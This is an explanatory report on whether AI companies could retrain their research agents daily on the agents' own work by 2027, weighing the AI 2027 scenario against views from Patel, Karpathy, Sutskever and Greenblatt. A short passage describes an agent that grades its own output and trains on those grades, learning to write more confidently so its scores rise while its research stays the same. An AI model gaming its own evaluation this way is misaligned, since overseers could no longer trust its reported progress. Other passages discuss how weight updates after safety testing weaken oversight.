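# Could frontier AI research agents be trained continuously while they work by 2027?

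## What it would mean to train a research agent while it works

Continuously training an AI research agent means repeatedly updating its underlying model on the research it does, while it stays in service. A research agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out AI research tasks over many steps. It reads papers, writes code, runs experiments, examines the results and decides what to run next. AI companies already use such agents in much of their own research, but the model usually does not change while it works. Some forecasts of fast AI progress assume that by the end of 2027 at least one leading developer will be retraining its agents every day on what they did the day before.

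The phrase "trained while it works" covers very different arrangements. A developer might release a new model every two months, trained partly on records of how people used the last one, or its agent's network might change slightly after each failed experiment. Releasing new models every few months is close to ordinary practice, while an agent that changes after each experiment is mostly a research topic. Evidence that a developer can do one tells us little about whether it can do the other.

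### How a language model normally learns

A language model is a neural network that uses many billions of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training sets these weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm calculates which small change to each weight would have made the correct text more likely, and applies it. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

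Later stages of training start from the pretrained network. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data or tasks, such as a few thousand worked solutions to programming problems. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. If the task is to write a program, the reward can be whether the program passes its tests.

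During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. They can test a checkpoint, put it into service or train it further. A model with a product name is, roughly, a checkpoint that its developer chose to put into service, together with the software around it. From then on the weights stay fixed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) sums up this life cycle as "Train → Freeze → Evaluate → Deploy". Safety testing depends on the freeze because it gives users the same model that evaluators examined, until the next version replaces it. But the model learns nothing from its users in between. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* calls the practice expensive, slow and "a terrible way to learn", since the world does not deliver information in neatly packaged datasets.

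A model can adapt a little without any change to its weights. Through in-context learning, it can use the information in its current input, or context. The software around the model, often called a harness or scaffold, can also save notes to a file and put them back into the context another day.

### One failed experiment on a Monday

An invented example shows how much the grades of updating differ. On a Monday in January, a research agent at an AI company is looking for cheaper ways to train small models. It tries a compact number format with a high learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. After four hours, the run collapses. The agent repeats the run with the ordinary format, this time successfully, and concludes that the compact format doesn't work with a high learning rate.

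By Monday afternoon the lesson is in the agent's context, so the agent will not repeat the mistake in that session. If it adds the lesson to a shared notes file, other copies of the agent can read it on Tuesday. But the weights have not changed, so a copy that never opens the file is as likely as before to propose the bad combination and lose four hours on it.

Under periodic updating, the developer trains, tests and deploys a new version every few weeks or months. It stores Monday's log with many thousands of others. In March, staff decide which logs to use, turn them into training examples or practice tasks, and fine-tune a new version, which they deploy in April after evaluating it. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* sketches a faster variant, in which Anthropic would collect successful work sessions from its coding agent, Claude Code, and include them in the fine-tuning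 of a new model each month. A filter that keeps only successes might discard Monday's log, because the useful part of it is a failure. *Physical AI* (2026), which deals with robots, describes a fuller record, in which each episode is labelled as a success, a failure, a human takeover or a recovery, so that later training can use all of them.

Rolling updating runs the same cycle in hours or days. At midnight an automatic process collects Monday's logs, scores them and uses them to train a copy of the checkpoint that did Monday's work. If the new version passes its tests, it takes over on Tuesday or Wednesday. The daily weight updates in the *AI 2027* scenario (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) belong in this grade. One advantage over the April version is fresher data. Training data are on-policy when the version being trained produced them, and off-policy when an older version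 did. Monday's logs are close to on-policy on Monday night. By March the developer may have a newer model that makes different mistakes, and the mistakes in January's logs may no longer be the ones that need correcting.

The tests are hard to speed up. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for agents, recommends keeping a permanent set of tests built from past failures, followed by a staged rollout. The new version first runs alongside the old one without its answers being used, or handles a small share of real traffic, and the system automatically returns to the old version if results get worse. The survey also acknowledges that stronger checks slow down useful updates. Two days of testing fit easily into a quarterly update schedule, but a developer who updates daily would have to test several versions at once, and each lesson would arrive a few days late.

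Strict online learning has no separate training stage. If a run collapses at two o'clock, an update rule changes the agent's weights based on that one outcome, and a slightly different network proposes the next experiment at ten past two. IBM's *What is continual learning?* distinguishes online continual learning, which trains only on a stream that the model passes through once, from batch training, which can go over a stored dataset many times. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months, CodeBot is no longer the model that evaluators tested, although nobody decided to release a new one.

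In all three cases, the dates are the earliest at which Monday's record can affect the weights. Whether the model then behaves differently depends on its sample efficiency, meaning how much it improves from each example or attempt. One collapsed run among a hundred thousand logs may barely change the model. The model may also learn the wrong thing from it. It could become less likely to propose that exact pair of settings but still propose a very similar one, or it could start to avoid compact number formats altogether, even where they work well. Any update can also damage unrelated abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

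### What counts as continual learning

Researchers discuss most of this under the name of continual learning: acquiring lasting new knowledge and skills from ongoing experience without losing old ones. They disagree about where the new knowledge has to be stored. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for language-model agents, covers both an older and a newer usage, and a little notation makes the difference plain. Let θ stand for the weights, s for anything else the learner keeps between updates, and e for the new experience. A learning update is a rule U that takes these and returns new weights and a new stored state:

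(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

In classical usage, the goal is to change θ, and s holds only aids to training, such as stored examples or estimates of which weights matter most to earlier tasks. For language-model agents, s is the lasting state of the harness, and an update may change s, θ or both. An agent that records findings in its notes but never changes its weights therefore meets the definition. The definition numbers the updates in order but sets no limit on the time between them, so it does not distinguish an hourly schedule from a quarterly one.

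*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, sorts methods by when the learning takes place, where the new capability accumulates and what drives the update. The periodic, rolling and strict online grades mainly subdivide the "when"; in all three, the new capability accumulates in the weights.

Some people who work on AI safety define continual learning broadly. They count an agent as a continual learner if its work changes it in lasting ways, whether in its weights, context, memory store, surrounding program or tools. The more constantly it updates, the more it learns from each experience and the less it forgets, the better a continual learner it is. By this definition, coding agents that keep files of instructions and learned skills are already weak continual learners.

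Others use the term only for changes to a model's weights. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), uses it to mean updating a model's weights from deployment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explicitly excludes memory features and document retrieval, because a stored document that causes harm can be deleted, while nobody yet has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

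Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, propose a scale that covers both camps. At level CL1, the system adapts within a session but keeps nothing afterward. At CL2, it writes to an external store that later sessions can read. At CL3, its parameters change after deployment in response to experience. They call a system frozen only if it does none of these, so that its distribution of answers to a given question is the same at any time and for any user. This is stricter than everyday usage, in which a model with fixed weights and a notes file still counts as frozen. CL3 also includes changes to the agent's own architecture, not just its weights.

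| Where Monday's lesson ends up | Grade of updating | Level in Pacchiardi and colleagues | Broad definition | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The context of the current session | None | CL1 | Only if the session lasts long enough | No |
| A notes file that later sessions read | None | CL2 | Yes | No |
| A new version in April | Periodic | Outside the scale | Barely | No |
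| A new version on Tuesday or Wednesday | Rolling | CL3, or outside the scale | Yes | Unclear |
| The working agent's own weights, within minutes | Strict online | CL3 | Yes | Yes |

The fourth row is the hardest to classify and matters most for the 2027 forecasts. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions from AI providers because they lack "continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience". A nightly process that no human starts or approves seems to have that quality, even though each morning's model is formally a new version. If a team signs off every update, the case for CL3 is weaker. The Oxford account contrasts weights that follow live use with training that stays apart from use. A rolling system has features of both, because its weights track recent work with a day's delay, but every version that anyone works with is a fixed checkpoint that has been through some tests. When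 a system is said to learn continually, it is therefore worth asking how often its weights change and what happens before the new ones go into service, since the label doesn't establish either.

### Which copy learns, and who uses it

A developer can run thousands of copies of one agent, all with the same weights. Under rolling updating, no copy learns from its work the way a person does. The copy that lost four hours on Monday keeps its fixed weights until the developer retires it. Meanwhile, the developer trains another copy of the same checkpoint on Monday's records, and that copy then takes over. If this happens midway through a week-long project, the updated copy can continue from the old one's notes and context. For the company's research output, this may be nearly as good as an agent that learns for itself, provided the delay between the work and the update is short compared with the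 project.

Strict online learning changes the weights of the agent doing the work, so the developer has to decide what happens to the other copies. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that updates can run separately for different users or centrally, in a single model. If every copy keeps its own weights, what one copy learns doesn't reach the others, and the developer soon has thousands of diverging models to maintain. If all copies share one set of weights, each copy changes throughout the day because of what happened to the others. Testing is harder in both cases. Pacchiardi and colleagues write that one would ideally test a system after each step of adaptation, but they consider this infeasible where updates are frequent and specific to each user.

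A looser arrangement can be mistaken for either of these. The sibling may train around the clock on practice material, such as coding problems, games and mathematics, while the working copy's logs go unused. The developer could truthfully say that its model never stops training and that a version of it is always at work, even though Monday's failed run would never reach the weights. Judging such a claim therefore requires knowing where the training data came from.

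Developers can also use a checkpoint for their own research well before they release it, or without ever releasing it. Frequent updates are easier internally because the users are the company's own staff, the company owns the logs and experiment results, and no outside customers have built products that depend on the model behaving consistently. Outsiders know little about models that companies use only internally. Public release dates therefore give only a lower bound on how often a developer updates its models, and it may update them much more often internally.

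For the forecast to come true, a leading developer would have to be running research agents internally by 31 December 2027, with weights that change about once a day and training data that includes the agents' own research. Rolling updating would meet this requirement, even if the public never got access to the agents and no agent changed its own weights during a task. A demonstration on a small model would not be enough. From early October 2026, developers have a little under fifteen months.

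## The view that training will be nearly continuous by 2027

The most detailed forecast of research agents with daily weight updates is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and trains its models mainly to speed up AI research. OpenBrain updates its models more and more often, until training no longer has an end date.

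### From Agent-1 to Agent-2

OpenBrain's first strong research model, Agent-1, appears in late 2025. Kokotajlo and his co-authors remark that "finishes training" is already "a bit of a misnomer" by then, because OpenBrain frequently replaces its models with newer versions that it has trained on additional data or partly retrained to fix a weakness. This is periodic updating, though they don't say how often it happens. In early 2026, OpenBrain uses the improving versions for its own research.

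By January 2027, OpenBrain is training Agent-2 on large amounts of synthetic data, which models write and the company filters for quality. It also uses recordings of people carrying out long tasks, for which it pays them billions of dollars in total. OpenBrain runs RL almost continuously on a growing collection of difficult tasks, including video games, coding challenges and research problems. "Every day, the weights get updated to the latest version", which is trained on more data that the previous day's version produced. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call this "effectively" online learning. In this report's terms, it is rolling updating with data that stay close to on-policy.

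Nearly continuous training takes a lot of computing power. In the March 2027 chapter, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, three huge datacenters full of Agent-2 copies produce synthetic training data day and night, while two more update the weights. By June, computing power limits OpenBrain's progress, and the company decides to keep training its existing model with RL, which takes less computing power than starting new giant training runs.

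It is less clear how much of the data comes from real research. Games and coding challenges are only practice material. With Agent-3, the successor that arrives in March, practice and work are hard to tell apart. OpenBrain gives a thousand copies a few hundred chips, an internet connection and some research challenges, and scores them by how impressive their progress is. Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't specify where the challenges come from. If staff took them from the company's own research agenda, this would be training on the job.

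### A crude version that needs no breakthrough

Kokotajlo was more explicit in June 2025, when he replied to Patel's argument that the inability to learn on the job would hold AI back for years. He described a scenario in which OpenBrain fine-tunes its model further every week, and eventually every day, using a growing share of data from real work. He called the early 2027 version of this process "janky" and "unprincipled", and expected more elegant and effective methods to replace it in the scenario around the middle of that year.

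The main strength of this view is that the crude version, daily updating, requires little. Developers already know how to collect logs, score them, fine-tune a checkpoint and test the result. Daily updating repeats these steps on a shorter schedule and does not require a new kind of network.

The model also doesn't need to learn from as few examples as a human does. Even if one collapsed run barely changes the weights, a developer that runs thousands of agents can collect hundreds of similar cases in a day. That volume can make up for inefficient learning, at least for mistakes that many copies make. It helps much less with rare events, such as an unusual result that one agent sees once a month.

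Bad updates also do less harm inside a company than in a public product. If tests show that Tuesday's version is worse than Monday's, staff can discard it and keep Monday's checkpoint in service, losing a day of training compute. A slow decline in an ability that nobody tests for would be more serious, because dozens of later versions could build on the damaged one.

The harder requirement is a score for each piece of work. Coding tasks often come with automatic tests, whereas a research project may produce a plausible result whose value nobody can judge for months. The scenario's answer is a technique called iterated distillation and amplification. Let M₀ be the current model. OpenBrain first amplifies it: the model gets more time, tools and parallel attempts, and an equally intensive checking process selects the best results. Call this slow and costly system Amp(M₀). The company then distils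 it by training a new model, M₁, to reach the same results quickly, and repeats the cycle:

M₀ → Amp(M₀) → M₁ → Amp(M₁) → M₂ …

AlphaGo, the program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, learned this way. Searching through possible moves provided the amplification, and RL taught the network to choose good moves with less searching. For Monday's collapsed run, amplification would mean running follow-up experiments overnight until the agent had a well-supported explanation. The agent would then be trained on that explanation as well as the failure itself.

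In Go, the rules determine who has won. For research, the scenario relies on models to judge the results, and assumes that by early 2027 they will be good enough at assessing subjective qualities, such as how good a finished piece of work is. This is the most doubtful assumption in the case for the crude version. Kokotajlo and his co-authors acknowledge that research taste, the ability to choose worthwhile questions and experiments, is difficult to train because feedback is slow and examples are few. A daily update could therefore make an agent much better at running experiments but barely better at choosing which ones to run.

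### Would automated research supply the missing method?

Kokotajlo's second, more ambitious claim is that "flexible online learning" has even odds of arriving by the end of 2028. He means roughly what Patel finds missing, an agent that learns a job while doing it, which Patel gave even odds by 2032. Kokotajlo based his earlier date on AI research speeding up, not on any particular method. He argued that a company will first build a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, only much faster and more cheaply. This would speed up research on algorithms and lead to the full automation of AI research, which would speed things up again. Methods that seem likely to take until 2032 would then arrive later in the same year.

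*AI 2027* contains the numbers needed to check this. Its "progress multiplier" states how many weeks of ordinary algorithmic progress a company makes in one week with AI assistance, including the time that experiments take. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026. The latest version of Agent-1 brings it to 2, Agent-2 to 3 in January 2027, and Agent-3 to 4 in March and 10 in June. Suppose that flexible online learning needs seven years of ordinary research from mid-2025, which would match Patel's date. The method arrives when the sum of each multiplier m times the years t for which it applies reaches seven:

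m₁t₁ + m₂t₂ + m₃t₃ + … = 7

Half a year at ordinary speed and a year at 1.5 times that speed add up to two years of progress by the end of 2026, which leaves five years of progress still to make. The table shows when those five would be complete. The calculation is only an illustration, and neither Kokotajlo nor Patel made it.

| Multiplier from January 2027 | Seven years of research complete |
|---|---|
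| 3, then 4, then 10, as in the scenario | October 2027 |
| 3 throughout | September 2028 |
| 2 throughout | Mid-2029 |
| 1.5 throughout | Spring 2030 |

A constant multiplier of 3 gives a date close to Kokotajlo's, but the argument is circular if companies can reach that multiplier only with agents that already learn on the job. In the scenario, the first two values, 1.5 and 2, come from Agent-1, an ordinary model with frequent new versions, so they need no new form of learning. A multiplier of 2 would still bring the method forward by about three years. The value of 3 comes from Agent-2, which OpenBrain retrains every day, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't separate the effect of daily retraining from Agent-2's other advantages. The values of 4 and 10 come from Agent-3, which also has a new long-term memory that stores vectors of numbers instead of text. So part of the speed-up doesn't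 depend on lasting learning, but the steepest part may depend on whether crude daily updates work well enough to help researchers find a better method.

The superhuman coder raises a similar difficulty. Kokotajlo and his co-authors date it by extending measurements from METR, an organization that estimates how long the tasks AI systems can complete would take a person. They start from tasks of 30 minutes, and a superhuman coder must handle tasks of a little over a year at an 80% success rate. The first doubling takes four months, and each doubling is 15% easier than the one before. Going from 30 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about twelve doublings. If "15% easier" means that each takes 15% less time, the twelve doublings take 23 months and end in March 2027. If every doubling took four months, they would take 48 months and end in April 2029.

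An engineer who spends a year on one project keeps learning throughout, and by the sixth month she knows which parts of the code are fragile and which ideas have failed. If agents cannot retain such lessons, their progress may stall at tasks much shorter than a year, and the speed-up would first require the learning that Kokotajlo expects it to produce. In that case, his view holds only if notes, long contexts and frequent new versions are enough for the coding part of research. Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, says that in the scenario, efficient learning from little data comes after the explosion in research speed and results from it. That order is logically consistent, but whether agents without lasting learning can get far enough to start the process is an empirical question.

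The multiplier is also an average over all algorithmic research, and progress on a single invention may be faster or slower. A learning method can work well in a small network and fail in a large one, so someone has to test it at scale, and faster coders do little to shorten a training run. The scenario allows for such limits. OpenBrain's 200,000 copies of Agent-3 match 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed, yet overall algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as without AI. How much these limits matter for continual learning depends on how many ideas are missing. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told an interviewer that the field was "three or four or five" big papers away from solving it, as Transformer reported. If the number is that small, even a modest multiplier could shorten the wait by years, but if the missing piece is one idea that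 nobody has thought of, it is harder to predict when faster research would produce it.

### Anthropic's predictions and its prospectus

Some of the optimism comes from people with access to unpublished results. In August 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said the company had "some evidence" that continual learning was another problem "not as difficult as it seems". In December Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that 2026 would be the year continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way". The publication Transformer reported that outsiders were wondering whether the company's researchers knew something that others did not.

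By early November 2026, nothing public had clearly confirmed Douglas's forecast. In an essay that year, Patel still described learning on the job as the next big breakthrough. The forecast is hard to score because the word "satisfying" doesn't specify a test. On a generous reading, the coding-tool company Cursor might qualify, since it retrains a model on live use every few hours. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, sets a much higher standard. He thinks a system with human-level learning would gather its own training data from arbitrary new experiences, work out which problem it was facing, and absorb the lesson without overwriting old ones. Anthropic might have made progress it hasn't disclosed, but the lack of clear public confirmation ten months into the forecast year is some evidence against the forecast.

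Anthropic has disclosed more about the other half of Kokotajlo's argument, the effect of AI on the speed of research. In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, it reported that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to its own models and that this was speeding up the work. It also said "We are not there yet" about recursive self-improvement, which it defines as an AI system autonomously designing and developing its own successor.

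Anthropic returned to the subject in its S-1, which companies file with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the October version as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it plans to manage the risks of more capable models.

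The statement is narrower than it sounds. *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* (UA.News) relays a TechCrunch report that the statement rests on an internal assessment of future models, and that Anthropic has not found any current model to be past the threshold. The company also admitted that it had not always noticed earlier accelerations promptly. The statement comes from a list of risks in a share prospectus, which is an odd place to look for a forecast. Companies have legal reasons to mention anything that might happen, and an AI company also gains from telling investors that its next model may be extraordinarily capable.

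Still, the filing and the June account support the step in Kokotajlo's argument that seemed most likely to be circular. Anthropic reports faster research while its public models keep fixed weights between versions, so unless it already uses something very different internally, some acceleration is possible without agents that learn on the job. Neither document is good evidence for daily updates, because a company could meet a threshold for the speed of progress with agents whose weights change four times a year.

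One part of the amended filing may even slow the cycle. UA.News reports that Anthropic does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to develop new frontier models fully autonomously, without meaningful human oversight, and that it is considering a policy change to keep people in control. Supervised daily updates would be compatible with this, but if staff had to understand and approve each new version, they would have very little time to do it.

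### The dates at a slower pace

Kokotajlo and his co-authors did not present January 2027 as a confident prediction. When they published, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI (AI with general human-level abilities), but their medians were later. The co-authors' medians for the superhuman coder, which the scenario places in March 2027, ranged from 2028 to 2030. They also thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to about five times slower or faster. In his reply to Patel, Kokotajlo put his own median for the superhuman coder at early 2028, about a year later than in the scenario. If daily updating were also delayed by a year, it would begin in January 2028, just after this report's deadline.

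Another way to adjust the dates is to stretch the whole timetable. January 2027 is 21 months after publication. If events run at 90% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 21 ÷ 0.9, or about 23 months. The table applies the same calculation to two later steps.

| Step in the scenario | Original date | At 90% | At 75% | At 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily weight updates | January 2027 | March 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
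| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | June 2027 | November 2027 | March 2028 |
| Better learning methods replace the crude version | About June 2027 | September 2027 | March 2028 | August 2028 |

Daily updating would still begin by the end of 2027 if the pace were at least about 64% of the scenario's. At 60%, it would begin in March 2028. The better methods are more sensitive to delay, and of the three slower paces, they would arrive before the end of 2027 only at 90%.

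These dates come from arithmetic and are not anyone's forecast. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published gradings of how the pace of real events compared with it, but these did not cover how often developers update their models' weights. There is also no strong reason for update frequency to follow the general pace of AI progress. A developer could move to daily fine-tuning with a model no better than its current one if the gains justified the cost of training and testing. It could also have a model as capable as Agent-2 and still update it every two months, if its agents' notes already contained most of what they would learn from nightly training.

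## The view that learning on the job is an unsolved bottleneck

Kokotajlo's June 2025 forecast replied to an essay by Patel, who had spent more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast. Patel (2025) asked models to clean up automatic transcripts, pick out clips to post and write essays with him passage by passage. He rated the results five out of ten, even though these are short tasks that start and end in text, which models ought to do well. He lengthened his timeline for AGI because the models didn't get better with practice as a person would.

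### Why a good first attempt isn't enough

Patel thinks learning on the job, more than raw intelligence, is the main reason people are useful. A new video editor may know less than a language model and do worse in her first week, but after six months she knows what the audience likes, has worked out why some clips failed and has found many small ways to save time. A model can start out better than the average person, but its user is "stuck with the abilities you get out of the box".

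Users mostly try to teach a model by writing better instructions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student starts to play, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. However many students try, the notes will never be good enough for one of them to play well on the first attempt.

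Models do learn within a session. When Patel wrote essays with one, its early paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote a paragraph himself, its next suggestions could be good. The model lost this grasp of his taste when the session ended. Claude Code compresses a long session into a text summary to preserve such lessons, but Patel found that it would often undo an optimization they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it.

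RL changes the model's weights, but someone has to build a practice environment for each skill, and Patel's editors became good without such environments. A smarter model might turn a user's comments into practice problems for itself and train on those. Patel thought this sounded very hard, and he didn't know how well it would carry over to different kinds of work. He concluded that there was "no obvious way to slot in online, continuous learning" to the models of the time.

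That conclusion applies more to strict online learning than to rolling updating, which can use ordinary fine-tuning. For rolling updating, the doubt raised by Patel's argument is whether a nightly training run would teach an agent the kind of thing his editors learned.

### What the 2032 forecast covers

Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human ...". In his test case, an AI video editor that had worked for him for six months should have "as much actionable, deep understanding" of his preferences, his channel and his audience as a human editor would.

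Patel's 2032 date is for something much harder than daily weight updates. A research agent that gets slightly better at running experiments each night would fulfil the 2027 forecast, even if it needed a thousand examples to learn what a junior colleague learns from two. It would fail Patel's test because it learns too slowly and because AI research is only one kind of white-collar work. But an agent with fixed weights and an excellent memory might pass, since his wording doesn't mention weights.

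Even for the higher bar, a median of 2032 leaves some chance of success by the end of 2027. Patel describes his probability distributions as "super wide" and AGI timelines as "very lognormal", meaning that the chance per year is highest fairly early and then tails off. He expects it to drop after 2030, because developers can't keep multiplying their training compute by four every year. Suppose that the wait T for human-like learning follows a lognormal distribution with a median of seven years from mid-2025. The chance that it ends within two and a half years is

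P(T < 2.5) = Φ(ln(2.5 / 7) / σ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and σ sets the width. With σ = 0.7, about two-thirds of the probability lies between 3.5 and 14 years, and the chance is about 7%. With σ = 1, the range widens to between 2.6 and 19 years, and the chance is about 15%. Patel didn't give a value for σ, so these numbers only illustrate what his median allows.

He also expects plenty of warning, because companies have reason to release innovations quickly. He thinks "a broken early version of continual learning" will appear before anything that learns like a human. Kokotajlo's crude daily fine-tuning would fit that description, so the two men may disagree less about 2027 itself than their median forecasts suggest.

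### Other accounts of what is missing

Karpathy's estimate is later still. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *AGI is still a decade away*, that it would take about ten years before companies could use agents like employees or interns. That estimate covers several problems together, including the lack of continual learning, too little intelligence, poor computer use and weak handling of anything other than text. He considers these problems solvable but difficult, and he based the number on intuition from about 15 years of watching how predictions in the field turned out.

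He was more specific about why lessons in the weights differ from lessons in the context. What a model learned in training is "a hazy recollection", like a book that someone read a year ago, while the contents of its context are directly available, like working memory. Asked about a book from memory, a model will often be roughly right, but it does much better with the chapter in front of it. Patel put numbers on the difference, using the version of Meta's Llama 3 that has 70 billion weights. Each weight takes up 16 bits, and training covered 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The weights therefore have room for

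70 billion × 16 / 15 trillion ≈ 0.075 bits per token

Each token in the context adds 320 kilobytes to the key-value cache, the record of earlier tokens that the model uses to produce the next one. That is about 35 million times 0.075 bits, but this ratio compares storage space, and the cache is a very bulky way to hold text. Llama 3 has about 128,000 different tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one, which is only about 230 times 0.075 bits. Even so, training has to discard most of the detail. After a nightly update, an agent might have a better sense of which settings are risky without remembering the exact learning rate that failed on Monday.

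Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the deeper problem is generalization, or how well a model applies what it has learned to new cases. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever thinks the second will probably have the better career, and that models resemble the first, only more so.

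Poor generalization is a bigger problem for daily updating than slow learning, because more logs may not fix it. From a thousand logs of collapsed runs, the model may learn about those runs and little else, and research agents spend much of their time on things nobody has tried before. Sutskever nevertheless wants systems to learn on the job. The technology news site The Decoder reports that he imagines a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that knows little at first and becomes competent by trial and error after release.

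In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) use a framework that scores models on ten equally weighted human abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% overall and its GPT-5 scored 57%, but both got zero for long-term memory storage, which Khoja and Hiscott equate with continual learning. The models got zero because they kept nothing from one session to the next, and the score doesn't measure how hard the problem is to solve. To judge difficulty, Khoja and Hiscott distinguish between problems that need ordinary engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, or a paradigm shift on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They think continual learning is the only gap that needs more than ordinary engineering, and that a standard breakthrough will probably be enough.

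Khoja also gives even odds that a company will have released a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028. A model that stores no lasting memories can score at most 90%, so his forecast implies at least even odds that a model will earn over half the marks for memory storage by then. That date is close to Kokotajlo's for flexible online learning. People who agree that continual learning is the main bottleneck can still disagree by years about when it will be solved.

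Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that the problem is that people do the model's learning for it. Engineers collect the data, design the rewards and rebuild the model when the world changes, while the deployed model learns "essentially nothing". A child, by contrast, decides for herself when to watch, when to try something and when to ask. The researchers propose a design in which System A learns by observing, System B learns by acting and System M decides what to learn from and how. Developers would have to optimize System M over millions of simulated lifetimes to get a good one, as The Indian Express explains in *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*. The proposal is a roadmap and doesn't include a working large-scale system.

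By their standard, a training process that engineers designed would not be autonomous learning, even if it ran every night. But a developer could update its agents daily without meeting that standard. Research agents could also take over much of the engineers' work, by choosing which logs to use and writing the practice tasks, without any System M inside the model.

### A gap of degree

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied to Patel in the comments on the 2025 essay. He agreed with much of it and had a similar median date, roughly 2032, for AI making things "go crazy", but he disagreed that RL is different in kind from human learning. He guessed that people at work mostly notice when something went well or badly, because a colleague tells them or they look at the result, and then adjust. RL can follow the same pattern.

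Greenblatt thought it worked less well for current models because of their weak sample efficiency and self-verification. Self-verification has to stay reliable even when training pushes against it. If an agent grades confident writing slightly too highly and trains on its own grades, it will learn to write more confidently, and its grades will rise while its research stays the same. Greenblatt called both weaknesses quantitative and said models were improving on both.

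If he is right, daily updating doesn't depend on one particular invention. It becomes worthwhile once models are good enough at both for the work in question, which happens sooner for narrow tasks with many examples. Greenblatt believed that simple fine-tuning with a bit of RL would already solve Patel's podcast problems, and that an AI could probably run the training itself. Nobody had turned this into an easy product because developers had simpler improvements to make first. Agents in June 2025 usually failed for other reasons, such as getting confused mid-task. As developers fix those, the inability to learn should account for a larger share of the remaining failures, and developers should have more reason to work on it.

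He also expected AI to automate AI research fully before it matched the best humans at learning from few examples. He estimated the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, more than 3,000 times as many. A model that learned as efficiently as a person, with similar compute, would therefore quickly become far better than any human. So the first fully automated research agents would probably learn less efficiently than people do, or need much more compute to learn as well. This favours rolling updates on large amounts of data over an agent that learns from each experiment.

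A difference of degree can still be very large. Patel later put models' sample efficiency during training at a millionth of a human's.

### Patel's case for putting lessons back in the weights

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel considered whether long contexts could make weight updates unnecessary. An employee may need six months to become productive, so perhaps an agent could keep six months of work in its context. He thinks this won't scale. At Llama 3's 320 kilobytes per token, a million tokens take up 320 gigabytes, and the key-value cache that stores them grows with every task. More compact designs exist, but Patel also sees an advantage in losing detail. He says that people notice what different cases have in common when they compress their experience into a few intuitions, while some people with near-perfect recall of random tables struggle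 with abstractions.

He also considers it wasteful that very little of the experience models gain while working for users improves them, since this is where they encounter real organizations and make real mistakes. He estimates that developers use 30% to 50% of their compute to run models for users. He adds that nobody can create a simulator in which a model could practise skills such as building a business thousands of times, so it has to learn them from scarce real experience.

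A model can learn from one example in its context but needs a great many to learn through weight updates. Patel points out that companies have so far shipped online learning only where millions of users teach the model the same thing. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests code edits, handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions users accept. Information about how one company's teams and systems fit together appears only in that company's sessions, which contain too little data for this kind of training.

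This obstacle is smaller for a developer's own research agents, because thousands of copies work for the same organization, on the same code and chips. The developer also avoids an inefficiency that Patel describes in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026). Chips run a set of weights efficiently only when many requests use it at once, more than 2,400 for a model such as DeepSeek V3. A single user with private weights might need over a hundred times as much compute per request, but thousands of identical agents can share one set. Lessons from a single unusual project are still difficult to learn, and some of these may be the most valuable in research.

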